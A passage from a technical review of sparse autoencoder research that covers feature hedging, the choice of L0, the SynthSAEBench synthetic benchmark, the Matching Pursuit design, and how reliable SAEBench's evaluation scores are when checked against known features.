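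With 200 dimensions, the words also clustered by meaning, in groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when the group added weight decay. Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, formed clusters too, so a word's place in a sensible cluster does not show that the network represents it well.

The network can use both mechanisms on a single feature, as it does for the word "Beatles". When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it. In real passages, the network explains more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles". When related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false positive.

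The independent-feature account therefore wrongly predicts that networks keep overlaps small and treat them as noise, but its account of filtering still holds. Most of the words that a network with 800 dimensions represented well depended on filtering: a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words to the group's threshold of 0.5, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

Correlations also make the arrangement of feature directions more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), by several of the same researchers, compares the angles between these directions in networks trained from different random starting weights. For 30 features in ten dimensions, the angles correlated at only 0.17 between networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, and at 0.88 when correlations extended across all the features. *Spectral Superposition*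 distinguishes between incidental interference, which comes from a lack of room, and structural interference between related features.

Circles can also form in a network without correlations in the data. In modular addition, each number is equally likely to occur with any other, but circles still appear because the network needs sines and cosines to compute the answer. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether features that lie close together also occur together in the data. If they don't, the network has probably learned the shape because its task requires it.

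### Words as features

A testbed built from word counts has real frequencies and correlations, along with a known list of features and their directions. But the list is correct only because the network's task is to copy words. "Bank" counts as one feature whether the passage is about rivers or money, and two synonyms count as two features. The data also discard word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same sample, although a language model has to represent differences like this.

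The strength of the correlations is also partly a design choice. When the group put more text into each sample, more words were active, fewer principal components were enough to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. The main results held on a second collection of web text with ten records per sample, and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far in its input. The clusters and circles therefore appear in more than one setting, but the balance between constructive interference and filtering probably depends on the setting.

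The data contains a hierarchy but no labels for it. Within the cluster of science words, the network with 200 dimensions formed smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The researchers had to sort the words into categories afterwards, using a language model and then correcting the result by hand. The data also breaks the rule that a child requires its parent, because a passage can mention a retriever without containing the word "dog". An is-a relation between two meanings appears only as a correlation between two words, so the dataset can't show directly whether an SAE has kept a parent feature intact.

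Without the ReLU, the best network is exactly the PCA projection, which one can compute from the data. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of which mechanism will dominate when the ReLU is present. They propose the setting as a benchmark for SAEs but did not test any SAEs on it. The main experiments on SAEs and correlation use smaller datasets whose correlations the researchers chose.

### Feature hedging

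Feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features, is easiest to see when the SAE has only one latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained such an SAE on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 was active in 25% of samples, and they varied how often feature 2 was active with it.

The cause is the squared reconstruction error, and a simplified calculation shows how it works. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 whenever feature 1 is present and never otherwise. The error is lowest when the decoder's bias equals the average activation vector of the samples without feature 1, and the bias plus the latent's direction equals the average of the samples with it. The latent's direction is then the difference between the two averages,

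$$f_1 + \bigl[P(f_2 \text{ given } f_1) - P(f_2 \text{ given no } f_1)\bigr]\,f_2 .$$

The bracket is positive for positively correlated features, negative for negatively correlated ones and zero for independent ones. The trained SAEs followed this pattern:

| Relation | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is absent | Calculated share of $f_2$ | Share in the trained SAE |
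|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | none |
| Feature 2 is a child of feature 1 | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | about +0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | positive, if the sparsity penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | negative |

In the independent case, the bias learned feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, as the calculation implies. For a parent and child, the latent can also fire more strongly when the child is present, which the calculation does not include. *Feature hedging*, an earlier post by the same group, derives the exact minimum for an SAE whose encoder and decoder use the same weights. Its equation gives a share of 0.24 at these frequencies.

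A stronger sparsity penalty helps only in the third case, where including some of feature 2 makes the latent fire on samples that contain feature 2 alone. The penalty discourages this extra firing. The other cases have no extra firing to penalize, because a child never appears without its parent and a negative share never causes the latent to fire more often.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both features whether they were positively or negatively correlated. In this example, correlation without hierarchy is therefore harmless as long as the SAE has enough latents for every feature. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption.

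Chanin and colleagues proposed giving the inner groups of latents in a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss to balance the two errors. On a toy dataset with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 made the two errors almost cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each group at about 0.75 times the next larger one improved most scores over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. However, one score kept improving at higher weights, and the researchers could not explain why. They also found that a single weight cannot always remove both errors.

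Another remedy, proposed in the earlier post, worked only on the toy data. It was to train with squared error first and then switch to the unsquared length of the error, which puts less emphasis on large errors. This removed hedging from the two-feature examples and nearly removed it from a test with 20 features and five latents, but hedging returned when the group raised the frequency of the omitted features from about 10% to 15%. On SAEs for a language model, switching the loss made no visible difference to any score.

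### Setting L0 too low

An SAE can also have a latent for every feature but be limited to too few active latents at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active in 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. The SAE had five latents and used BatchTopK, which allowed its L0 to be set exactly.

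At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. At 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0 but no component of each other, even though the researchers had started the SAE at the correct solution. When they changed the correlation to −0.4, the feature 0 components became negative. There was no mixing without correlation, and stronger correlations, positive or negative, caused more of it. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features. The researchers expect the same error to add a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" to a language-model SAE's latent for "French poetry".

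The wrong directions give a lower loss than the true ones. In a larger test with 50 randomly correlated features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Anyone comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed L0 would therefore reject the correct one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forerunner of this work, reports the same effect at an L0 much closer to the right value. At an L0 of 4, when the true value was 5, the trained SAE had an error of 0.42 and the correct one had an error of 0.53.

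Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that mixing lowers the error, but their proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. In their worked example, feature 1 appears alone in 40% of samples and with feature 2 in another 40%, and only one latent may fire. A latent that matches feature 1 exactly gives an expected error of 0.4, while one that mixes the features in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4 gives 0.154. Feature 2 never appears alone, so the features are parent and child rather than merely correlated. The general proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, so it implies positive mixing even for independent features, where the experiment found none, and for negatively correlated ones, where the experiment found negative mixing.

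The difference probably comes from the bias, which the trained SAEs have but the proof leaves out. When an SAE must sometimes leave out feature 0, the bias can supply the average missing amount, so the other latents only have to account for departures from that average. If feature 0 is missing more often than usual when feature 3 is present, a positive component of feature 0 in feature 3's latent reduces the error. If it is missing less often than usual, a negative component reduces the error.

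An L0 that is too high causes a different and usually milder problem than one that is too low. At an L0 of 18 instead of the correct 11, some latents mixed features but many remained correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE that began training at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, while one that began at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

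### Evidence from language models

To test for hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training the enlarged SAE and the original on the same text. If an old latent's direction had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old direction should lose that part. Absorption should change the old latent's encoder weights but not its direction. They measured how much the old directions had shifted along the new latents' directions, compared with the shift along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and fell steeply with size, but was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

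In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Hedging between related features would produce this result. However, random directions are a lenient comparison, because any change during training may favour the directions in which activations vary most.

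Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a way to detect mixing at a given L0 without knowing the true features. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap, so the researchers computed the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latents. On their toy data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0, and the minimum stayed close to the true L0 when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions. On the two language models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes restricted to a few SAE latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Most public SAEs for which the researchers found a reported L0 had an L0 below 100.

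The researchers advise using the measure to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, because the similarity is nearly flat over a wide range above 200 in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, perhaps because a BatchTopK SAE applies one firing threshold to all its latents. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's features, so the case for 200 depends on two indirect measures that agree.

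## SynthSAEBench: 16,384 known features with hierarchy and correlation

SynthSAEBench combines hierarchy, correlation, superposition and a long tail of rare features, whereas the small datasets mostly isolate one difficulty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built it as a common standard for comparing SAE designs, because scores on language models vary so much between training runs that the variation hides small improvements.

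### From random numbers to an activation vector

The generator first decides which features fire. For each sample, it draws one number $g_i$ per feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature $i$, which should fire with probability $p_i$, fires if its number exceeds a threshold:

$$z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i), \ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a feature that should fire in 20% of samples, the threshold is 0.84, because 20% of draws from a standard normal exceed it. Correlating the draws for two features correlates their firings without changing how often each one fires.

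A separate correlation for every pair would mean 134 million of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead derive all the correlations from 25 shared factors:

$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\delta).$$

Each row of $F$ holds one feature's random weights on the 25 factors, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\delta$ brings each feature's variance up to 1. The correlation between two features' numbers is therefore typically about $\sqrt{25} \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$, positive or negative. This is much weaker than the 0.4 in the five-feature test of SAEs whose L0 was too low.

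Each firing feature then receives a strength from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero:

$$c_i = z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The hierarchy comes next. The generator sets a child's strength to zero if its parent is inactive. If several mutually exclusive siblings are active, it keeps one at random and switches off the others. It then multiplies the remaining child's strength $c$ by the ratio of its parent's strength $s$ to the parent's average strength $m$, so the child's final strength is

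$$\frac{s}{m}\,c .$$

A strongly active "animal" thus comes with a strongly active "dog". Finally, the generator multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds a fixed offset $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

In an example tree, "animal" has two exclusive children, "dog" and "bird", and "bird" has one child, "sparrow". The average strength of "animal" is 5.

| | Animal | Dog | Bird | Sparrow |
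|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target firing rate | 20% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Corrected rate used for the threshold | 20% | 48% | 28% | 25% |
| Threshold | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Number drawn | 1.30 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Strength drawn | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Strength after the hierarchy rules | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |

All four numbers exceed their thresholds. "Dog" and "bird" cannot both stay active, so one is chosen at random, in this sample "dog". "Bird" is set to zero, and so is "sparrow" because its parent is inactive. "Animal" is 1.2 times as strong as usual, which raises "dog" from 4.5 to 5.4. The tree contributes $6.0\,d_{\text{animal}} + 5.4\,d_{\text{dog}}$ to the activation vector.

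The second row of the table contains the correction for firing rates. Without it, "dog" would need both its own 8% chance and its parent's 20% chance, and would fire in only 1.6% of samples. The corrected rate is

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{p_{\text{parent}}}\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j} \frac{p_j}{p_{\text{parent}}}\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the exclusive siblings. For "dog", the first factor is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 and the bracket is 1 + 0.04/0.2 = 1.2, which gives 0.48. "Dog" then fires unless "animal" is inactive or "bird" wins the random choice, so its actual rate is 0.2 × 0.48 × (1 − 0.28/2), or 8.3%. "Bird" fires in 4.3% of samples. Both are slightly above target.

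### The standard configuration

The standard benchmark places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their directions start out random, and a short optimisation then reduces the overlaps. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Average strengths fall from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest.

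The 128 trees extend three levels below the root, and each parent has four mutually exclusive children, so each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. The trees contain 10,880 features in total, leaving 5,504 outside them. The target firing rates follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the rate falls as a power of the feature's rank, in this case the square root. The rates are rescaled to run from 40% down to 0.05%. The generator fills the trees level by level in order of frequency, so the 128 most common features are the roots and no child has a higher target than its parent.

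With these settings, the correction cannot keep most firing rates on target. The feature at rank 1,000, for example, has a target of 1.0%, and its four children have targets of about 0.36% each. Exclusive children can't fire in 1.4% of samples if their parent fires in only 1.0%. Applying the generator's rules level by level, and ignoring the weak correlations, gives these average numbers of active features per sample:

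| Level | Features | Sum of target rates | Calculated average active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| First level of children | 512 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Second level | 2,048 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Third level | 8,192 | 20.6 | 7.1 |
| Outside the trees | 5,504 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 16,384 | 59 | 34 |

The calculated total matches the L0 of 34 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report, and the same calculation gives their figure of about 25 for the first 4,096 features. They say the correction substantially improves the match between target and actual rates, but features on the third level fire only about a third as often as specified.

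The shortfall also affects the kind of hierarchy in the data. For about three quarters of the parents, one of the four children is active in over 95% of the samples in which the parent is active. As in the punctuation example, a latent for the parent then adds little to an SAE that already has one for each child. Scaling children by their parents makes this absorption easier because it keeps the ratio of child to parent strength roughly constant.

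Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. They chose fewer latents than features because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents for their features. They limited the benchmark to 16,384 features to keep generation fast. The generator produces about 300,000 samples per second at that size and about 7,000 with a million features.

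### Results by architecture

They trained five SAE designs, including JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it. Each design was run five times at every L0 they tested, from 15 to 45. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's documentation gives exact scores at two of these settings:

| SAE design | F1 at L0 of 20 | F1 at L0 of 25 | MCC at L0 of 25 | Explained variance at L0 of 25 |
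|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Standard (L1 penalty) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Matching Pursuit has the highest explained variance but the lowest F1. The Matryoshka SAE has the best F1 and MCC at an L0 of 25, although three of the other designs explain more variance. But at an L0 of 20, its F1 is only about 0.04 higher than that of JumpReLU and BatchTopK, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC (0.753 against 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the Matryoshka SAE's drop at low L0 to latents that almost never fire. A modified training loss reduced the number of these latents but didn't eliminate them.

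Raising L0 lets more latents fire per sample, so an SAE detects more of a feature's appearances (higher recall) but also fires more often when the feature is absent (lower precision). JumpReLU and BatchTopK balance the two better at an L0 of 20 than at 25, the true value for the 4,096 most common features. The documentation attributes this to absorption. An SAE that has absorbed parent features needs fewer active latents, so forcing it to use 25 makes some fire wrongly.

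The supervised probes had an F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE, with a mean precision of 0.980 and a mean recall of 0.968. The researchers gave the probes labels and also tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1.

### Matching Pursuit

A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time. It starts with the activation vector as the residual, $r_0 = a$. At each step, it finds the latent direction $w$ with the largest product $w \cdot r_t$, records that product as the latent's activation, and subtracts the latent's contribution:

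$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w \cdot r_t)\,w.$$

It then repeats this on what remains. In the version used on SynthSAEBench, it takes exactly $k$ steps. A TopK SAE also chooses $k$ latents, but it scores them all at once on the original vector.

Costa, Fel and colleagues designed this SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* with hierarchies in mind. They built on evidence that language models place parents and children in perpendicular directions, while features on the same level may overlap. In their terms, a set of directions is conditionally orthogonal if

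$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ are on different levels.}$$

Matching Pursuit seems well suited to this structure. When the latents have unit length, each residual is perpendicular to the latent just subtracted, so the next step selects a latent based on what the last one did not capture.

Costa and colleagues tested SAEs on 20 features adapted from Bussmann and colleagues' tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children but kept the overlaps between siblings. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but gave siblings directions that partly opposed each other. Only Matching Pursuit recovered both the parent-child structure and the sibling overlaps, and Costa and colleagues called it "uniquely capable" of doing so under controlled conditions. It too made errors when they increased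 the overlap between siblings far enough, first in both kinds of structure and eventually mainly among siblings.

On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit has the lowest F1 of the five designs. Its latents also duplicate one another more. Ideally, each latent would have a different closest feature, but at an L0 of 25 the number of distinct closest features is only 83% of the number of latents, compared with almost 100% for the Matryoshka SAE.

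To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit. Its explained variance rose, but its MCC and F1 fell. They concluded that Matching Pursuit uses accidental overlaps, which they call superposition noise, to reconstruct activations without learning the features.

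A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose all 4,096 latents pointed in random directions. In one step, the best-matching latent would still capture about 5% of a given vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, and about 1% in 1,536 dimensions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), another paper on this design, emphasises that the reconstruction error keeps falling as the algorithm takes more steps. That property comes from the original matching pursuit algorithm and doesn't require the latents to match the features.

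The selection rule doesn't prevent absorption either. Suppose a parent and child point in perpendicular directions and both have strength 1. With the correct latents, Matching Pursuit needs two steps to reconstruct a sample that contains both. A latent pointing halfway between them has a dot product of about 1.41 with that sample, compared with 1 for either correct latent. If the SAE has learned this halfway latent, Matching Pursuit will select it first and finish in one step, leaving a step for another feature.

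The pattern also appears in a language model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained Matching Pursuit SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at the same L0. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best and the Matryoshka SAE worst. But Matching Pursuit did worse when probes could use only one or 16 latents, and it absorbed far more first-letter features. It also took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for a similar standard SAE. Chanin warned that the analysis was not rigorous because it covered few SAEs and a single layer.

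Costa and colleagues also found that Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations of four vision models better than other SAEs at the same L0, and took this as indirect evidence that it captures features a linear encoder misses. The SynthSAEBench result makes better reconstruction weak evidence for that claim. The result does not refute their 20-feature test, in which parents and children were exactly perpendicular and there were few wrong latents to choose from. Costa and colleagues also said that they did not intend Matching Pursuit as a superior SAE, and that its assumptions might not suit data without a hierarchy.

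Some researchers still see a need for more powerful encoders. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) argues that language models can pack features too densely for the linear decoding that ordinary SAEs rely on. It proposes an SAE that starts with a learned guess and repeatedly corrects it, keeping at most $k$ latents after each correction. The probes' F1 of 0.974 suggests that SynthSAEBench is not packed that densely, so a more powerful encoder would have little extra information to recover there.

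### Does failure on SynthSAEBench predict failure on a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test because its features are all linear directions, as SAEs assume, while some of a language model's features may not be.

This argument works only if the benchmark is at least as easy as a language model in every respect that affects the result, but the benchmark's features may overlap more. SynthSAEBench calculates that even ten trillion features in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions would have closest neighbours with a similarity below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. Since Matching Pursuit scores worse as features overlap more, its failure may be less severe in a large model. The benchmark's feature directions are also random, whereas trained toy networks arrange theirs according to which features occur together, for example by placing mutually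 exclusive features in opposite directions. Nobody has shown whether this difference makes an SAE's task easier or harder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the argument by listing five patterns found both on their benchmark and on language models. One is the Matryoshka SAE's combination of good latents and poor reconstruction, which also appears in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of evaluations for language-model SAEs. The others are Matching Pursuit's good reconstruction and poor latents, the gap between SAEs and probes, the trade-off between precision and recall, and the nearly equal performance of JumpReLU and BatchTopK. These similarities are good evidence that the data are not wholly artificial, but researchers already knew all five patterns from language models, so none was a prediction. The similarity between JumpReLU and BatchTopK is also weaker evidence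 than the others, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some JumpReLU settings for the synthetic data.

Another objection is that an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot give each of 16,384 features its own latent, so some hedging is likely. Imperfect scores might therefore reflect the SAE's limited size more than any fault in its design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that language-model SAEs face the same shortage, so designers have to find a way to recover features cleanly despite it.

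That is a good reason to build the benchmark this way, but it doesn't fully justify their further claim that the bottleneck lies in SAE designs and training, since part of the shortfall comes from having too few latents. Two later results help separate the causes. In comments on his post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin reported training only a decoder with 4,096 latents, using the true feature activations in place of an encoder, and reaching an MCC of about 0.87. So even with a perfect encoder, most of the gap between the Matryoshka SAE's 0.79 and a perfect 1 would remain unless a new loss or more latents raised that limit.

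F1 does not have such a low ceiling. In the same post, Chanin described having Claude, Anthropic's language model, repeatedly propose changes to the SAE, test them and write up the results. Starting from a Matryoshka SAE, Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to about 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84, still with 4,096 latents. Chanin had assumed that hedging would make such a high F1 impossible. Most of the shortfall in F1 therefore came from the SAE's design and training, as he and Garriga-Alonso had claimed.

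Korznikov and colleagues found similar failures even when SAEs had enough latents. In the simpler version of their test, where the features were independent and the SAE settings matched the data, a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

The improved SAE also shows that doing well on the benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work on language models. One of Claude's additions was an encoder that refines its first estimate over a few steps. With more than three steps, explained variance rose but the latents matched the true features less well, much as with Matching Pursuit. The version that worked on the benchmark seemed to fail on language models, and with smaller corrections Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from noise. He suspected that Claude had partly fitted the SAE to this one dataset, and he planned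 a set of varied datasets. Language-model benchmarks can't easily settle whether a change helps, because a proper test of one change can cost over $1,000 in computing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin also judged two of SAEBench's measures too unreliable to use.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real features may not all be linear directions, and that the benchmark's correlations and trees are simplified. They also don't know the right number of features, strength of correlation or amount of hierarchy, because nobody can measure these in a language model. They worry most that real networks have properties nobody has thought to include. They recommend using the benchmark to develop and diagnose designs before testing the promising ones on language models.

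### A deeper hierarchy and other variations

The right amount of hierarchy is unknown, so it matters whether the ranking of designs depends on it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a variant with the same 128 roots, but with two children per parent instead of four and six levels below the root instead of three. Each tree then has 127 features, so the trees contain 16,256 of the 16,384 features, up from 10,880. A feature at the bottom can fire only if all six of its ancestors do.

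SynthSAEBench trained every SAE design at an L0 of 25. The Matryoshka SAE again had the best F1 and MCC despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit reconstructed best but scored poorly on both measures of latent quality. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell between them, and the standard SAE did poorly on every measure.

The ranking therefore doesn't depend on the exact shape of the trees. A researcher who only wants to rank these five designs probably doesn't need to know whether a language model's hierarchy has three levels or six. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the number of children per parent and the share of features in trees changed along with it.

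It also doesn't show that the ranking would be the same without a hierarchy, since none of the reported variations removes the trees. The Matryoshka SAE was designed to keep parent features intact, so its lead would probably shrink without a hierarchy. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, which had no hierarchy, it did no better than BatchTopK when feature frequencies varied, and both recovered far fewer features than TopK. But those tests differed from SynthSAEBench in many other ways, such as having 32 features per dimension instead of 21. The cleanest comparison would run SynthSAEBench without the trees and keep everything else the same.

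The other variations also mostly did not change which SAEs performed best. Lowering all firing rates had little effect on the ranking. Making feature strengths more variable improved MCC but reduced F1, because weak firings became hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features. When strengths varied most, the standard SAE had the best MCC, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain why.

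Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every design except the Matryoshka SAE and slightly lowered F1. The researchers suggest that superposition and hierarchy have a larger effect than correlation, but they tested only weak correlations. They increased the scale of the factor weights from 0 to 0.25, but the procedure, as they describe it, shrinks all the weights whenever the shared factors would account for more than 99% of any feature's variance. With 25 factors and 16,384 features, this happens starting at a scale of about 0.13, so higher settings produce the same data, with a typical correlation of only about 0.08.

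## Checking evaluation metrics against known features

SAE designers usually choose between designs by their scores on a language model. SAEBench, the standard suite, scores SAEs indirectly, by measuring things that a good SAE should make possible, such as recognising a topic from a few SAE latents. Researchers can use synthetic data to check whether a higher score means a better SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin did this with SynthSAEBench, which supplies 16,384 known features with hierarchy and correlation. He measured the true quality of many SAEs with MCC and F1, then checked whether three SAEBench scores ranked them in the same order.

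### Three scores and their synthetic versions

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents carry a concept. It starts from texts with a yes-or-no label, such as whether the text is in French, and picks the $k$ latents that best separate the two groups. A linear probe then learns to predict the label from those latents alone, and the score is its accuracy on new texts. Chanin's synthetic version has 92 tasks, such as "is feature 1,347 active in this sample?" Some tasks join two or three features with "and" or "or", because a human concept need not match a single feature. A model might represent the letter L with separate features for uppercase and lowercase.

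Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether one can remove a concept without damaging similar ones. On a language model, it uses four classes of the same kind, such as four professions, with a probe for each. For one class, it finds the $N$ latents whose removal most damages that class's probe and sets them to zero. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the "nurse" probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score for "nurse" is 0.18. For the synthetic version, Chanin used 60 groups of four mutually exclusive siblings from the lowest level of the feature trees.

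Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on misleading data. Suppose all the doctors in the training texts are men and everyone else is a woman. A probe trained to recognise doctors may learn to recognise men instead. The test removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much the probe improves on balanced texts:

$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

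Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the probe's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. In the synthetic version, "doctor" and "man" are replaced by two features from different trees, so neither requires or excludes the other. The biased probe is trained only on samples with both features or neither.

Chanin also built tasks on which an SAE's score should be unrelated to its quality. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so he assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He then repeated sparse probing and TPP with rarer features. He could not do this for SCR because rare features almost never occur together.

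### Thirty-five SAEs and an oracle

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using the five designs from SynthSAEBench at seven L0 levels each, between 15 and 45. He added three damaged ones, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. He also built an oracle, whose decoder holds the first 4,096 true directions and whose encoder outputs their exact strengths. Its MCC and F1 are 1 by construction, so no trained SAE should score above it on a sound metric.

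The table gives rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of +1 means the score and the true measure rank the SAEs identically, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite rankings. The standard setting for TPP and SCR removes ten latents.

| Score | With MCC | With F1 | With MCC, rarer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | +0.49 | −0.22 | +0.19 |
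| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combined features | +0.87 | +0.51 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 | +0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 | +0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 | not tested |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 | not tested |

Sparse probing tracks MCC fairly well, but it is poor at distinguishing good SAEs from one another. With 16 latents, probes on almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

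Sparse probing tracks F1 less well because the probe sets its own threshold for each latent and so ignores weak, unwanted firings. It can warn that an L0 is too low, but it may miss the extra firing that comes with an L0 that is too high. This affects Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier argument about language models, which relied partly on sparse probing to suggest an L0 of around 200.

Sparse probing also doesn't use the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, its sparse probing score hardly changed (0.857 against 0.858), while its TPP and SCR scores fell to about zero. MCC wouldn't detect this damage either, because it matches directions to features regardless of their order.

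At its standard setting, TPP is almost uncorrelated with MCC and negatively correlated with F1. It tracks MCC better on the rarer features, which the SAEs have mostly not learned. Chanin suspects TPP responds to some mixing between the features an SAE represents and those it leaves out.

At SCR's standard setting, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, a flaw in the metric that is not visible from the trained SAEs alone. The oracle has a latent for every feature in these tasks, so missing features cannot explain its low score. A more likely reason is that the test removes ten latents, but the oracle represents the unwanted feature with only one, so most of the other nine belong to unrelated features. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents loses fewer unrelated features. Removing unrelated features would also explain why better SAEs score worse when the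 test removes 500 latents, since this probably deletes the target feature too.

### Changing the synthetic model

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the synthetic model, with halved firing rates, with firing rates 1.5 times as high, and with more variable feature strengths. These are the correlations with MCC among trained SAEs, at the standard settings:

| | Original | Halved rates | Higher rates | Variable strengths |
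|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAEs | 35 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.49 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| SCR | +0.65 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.90 |

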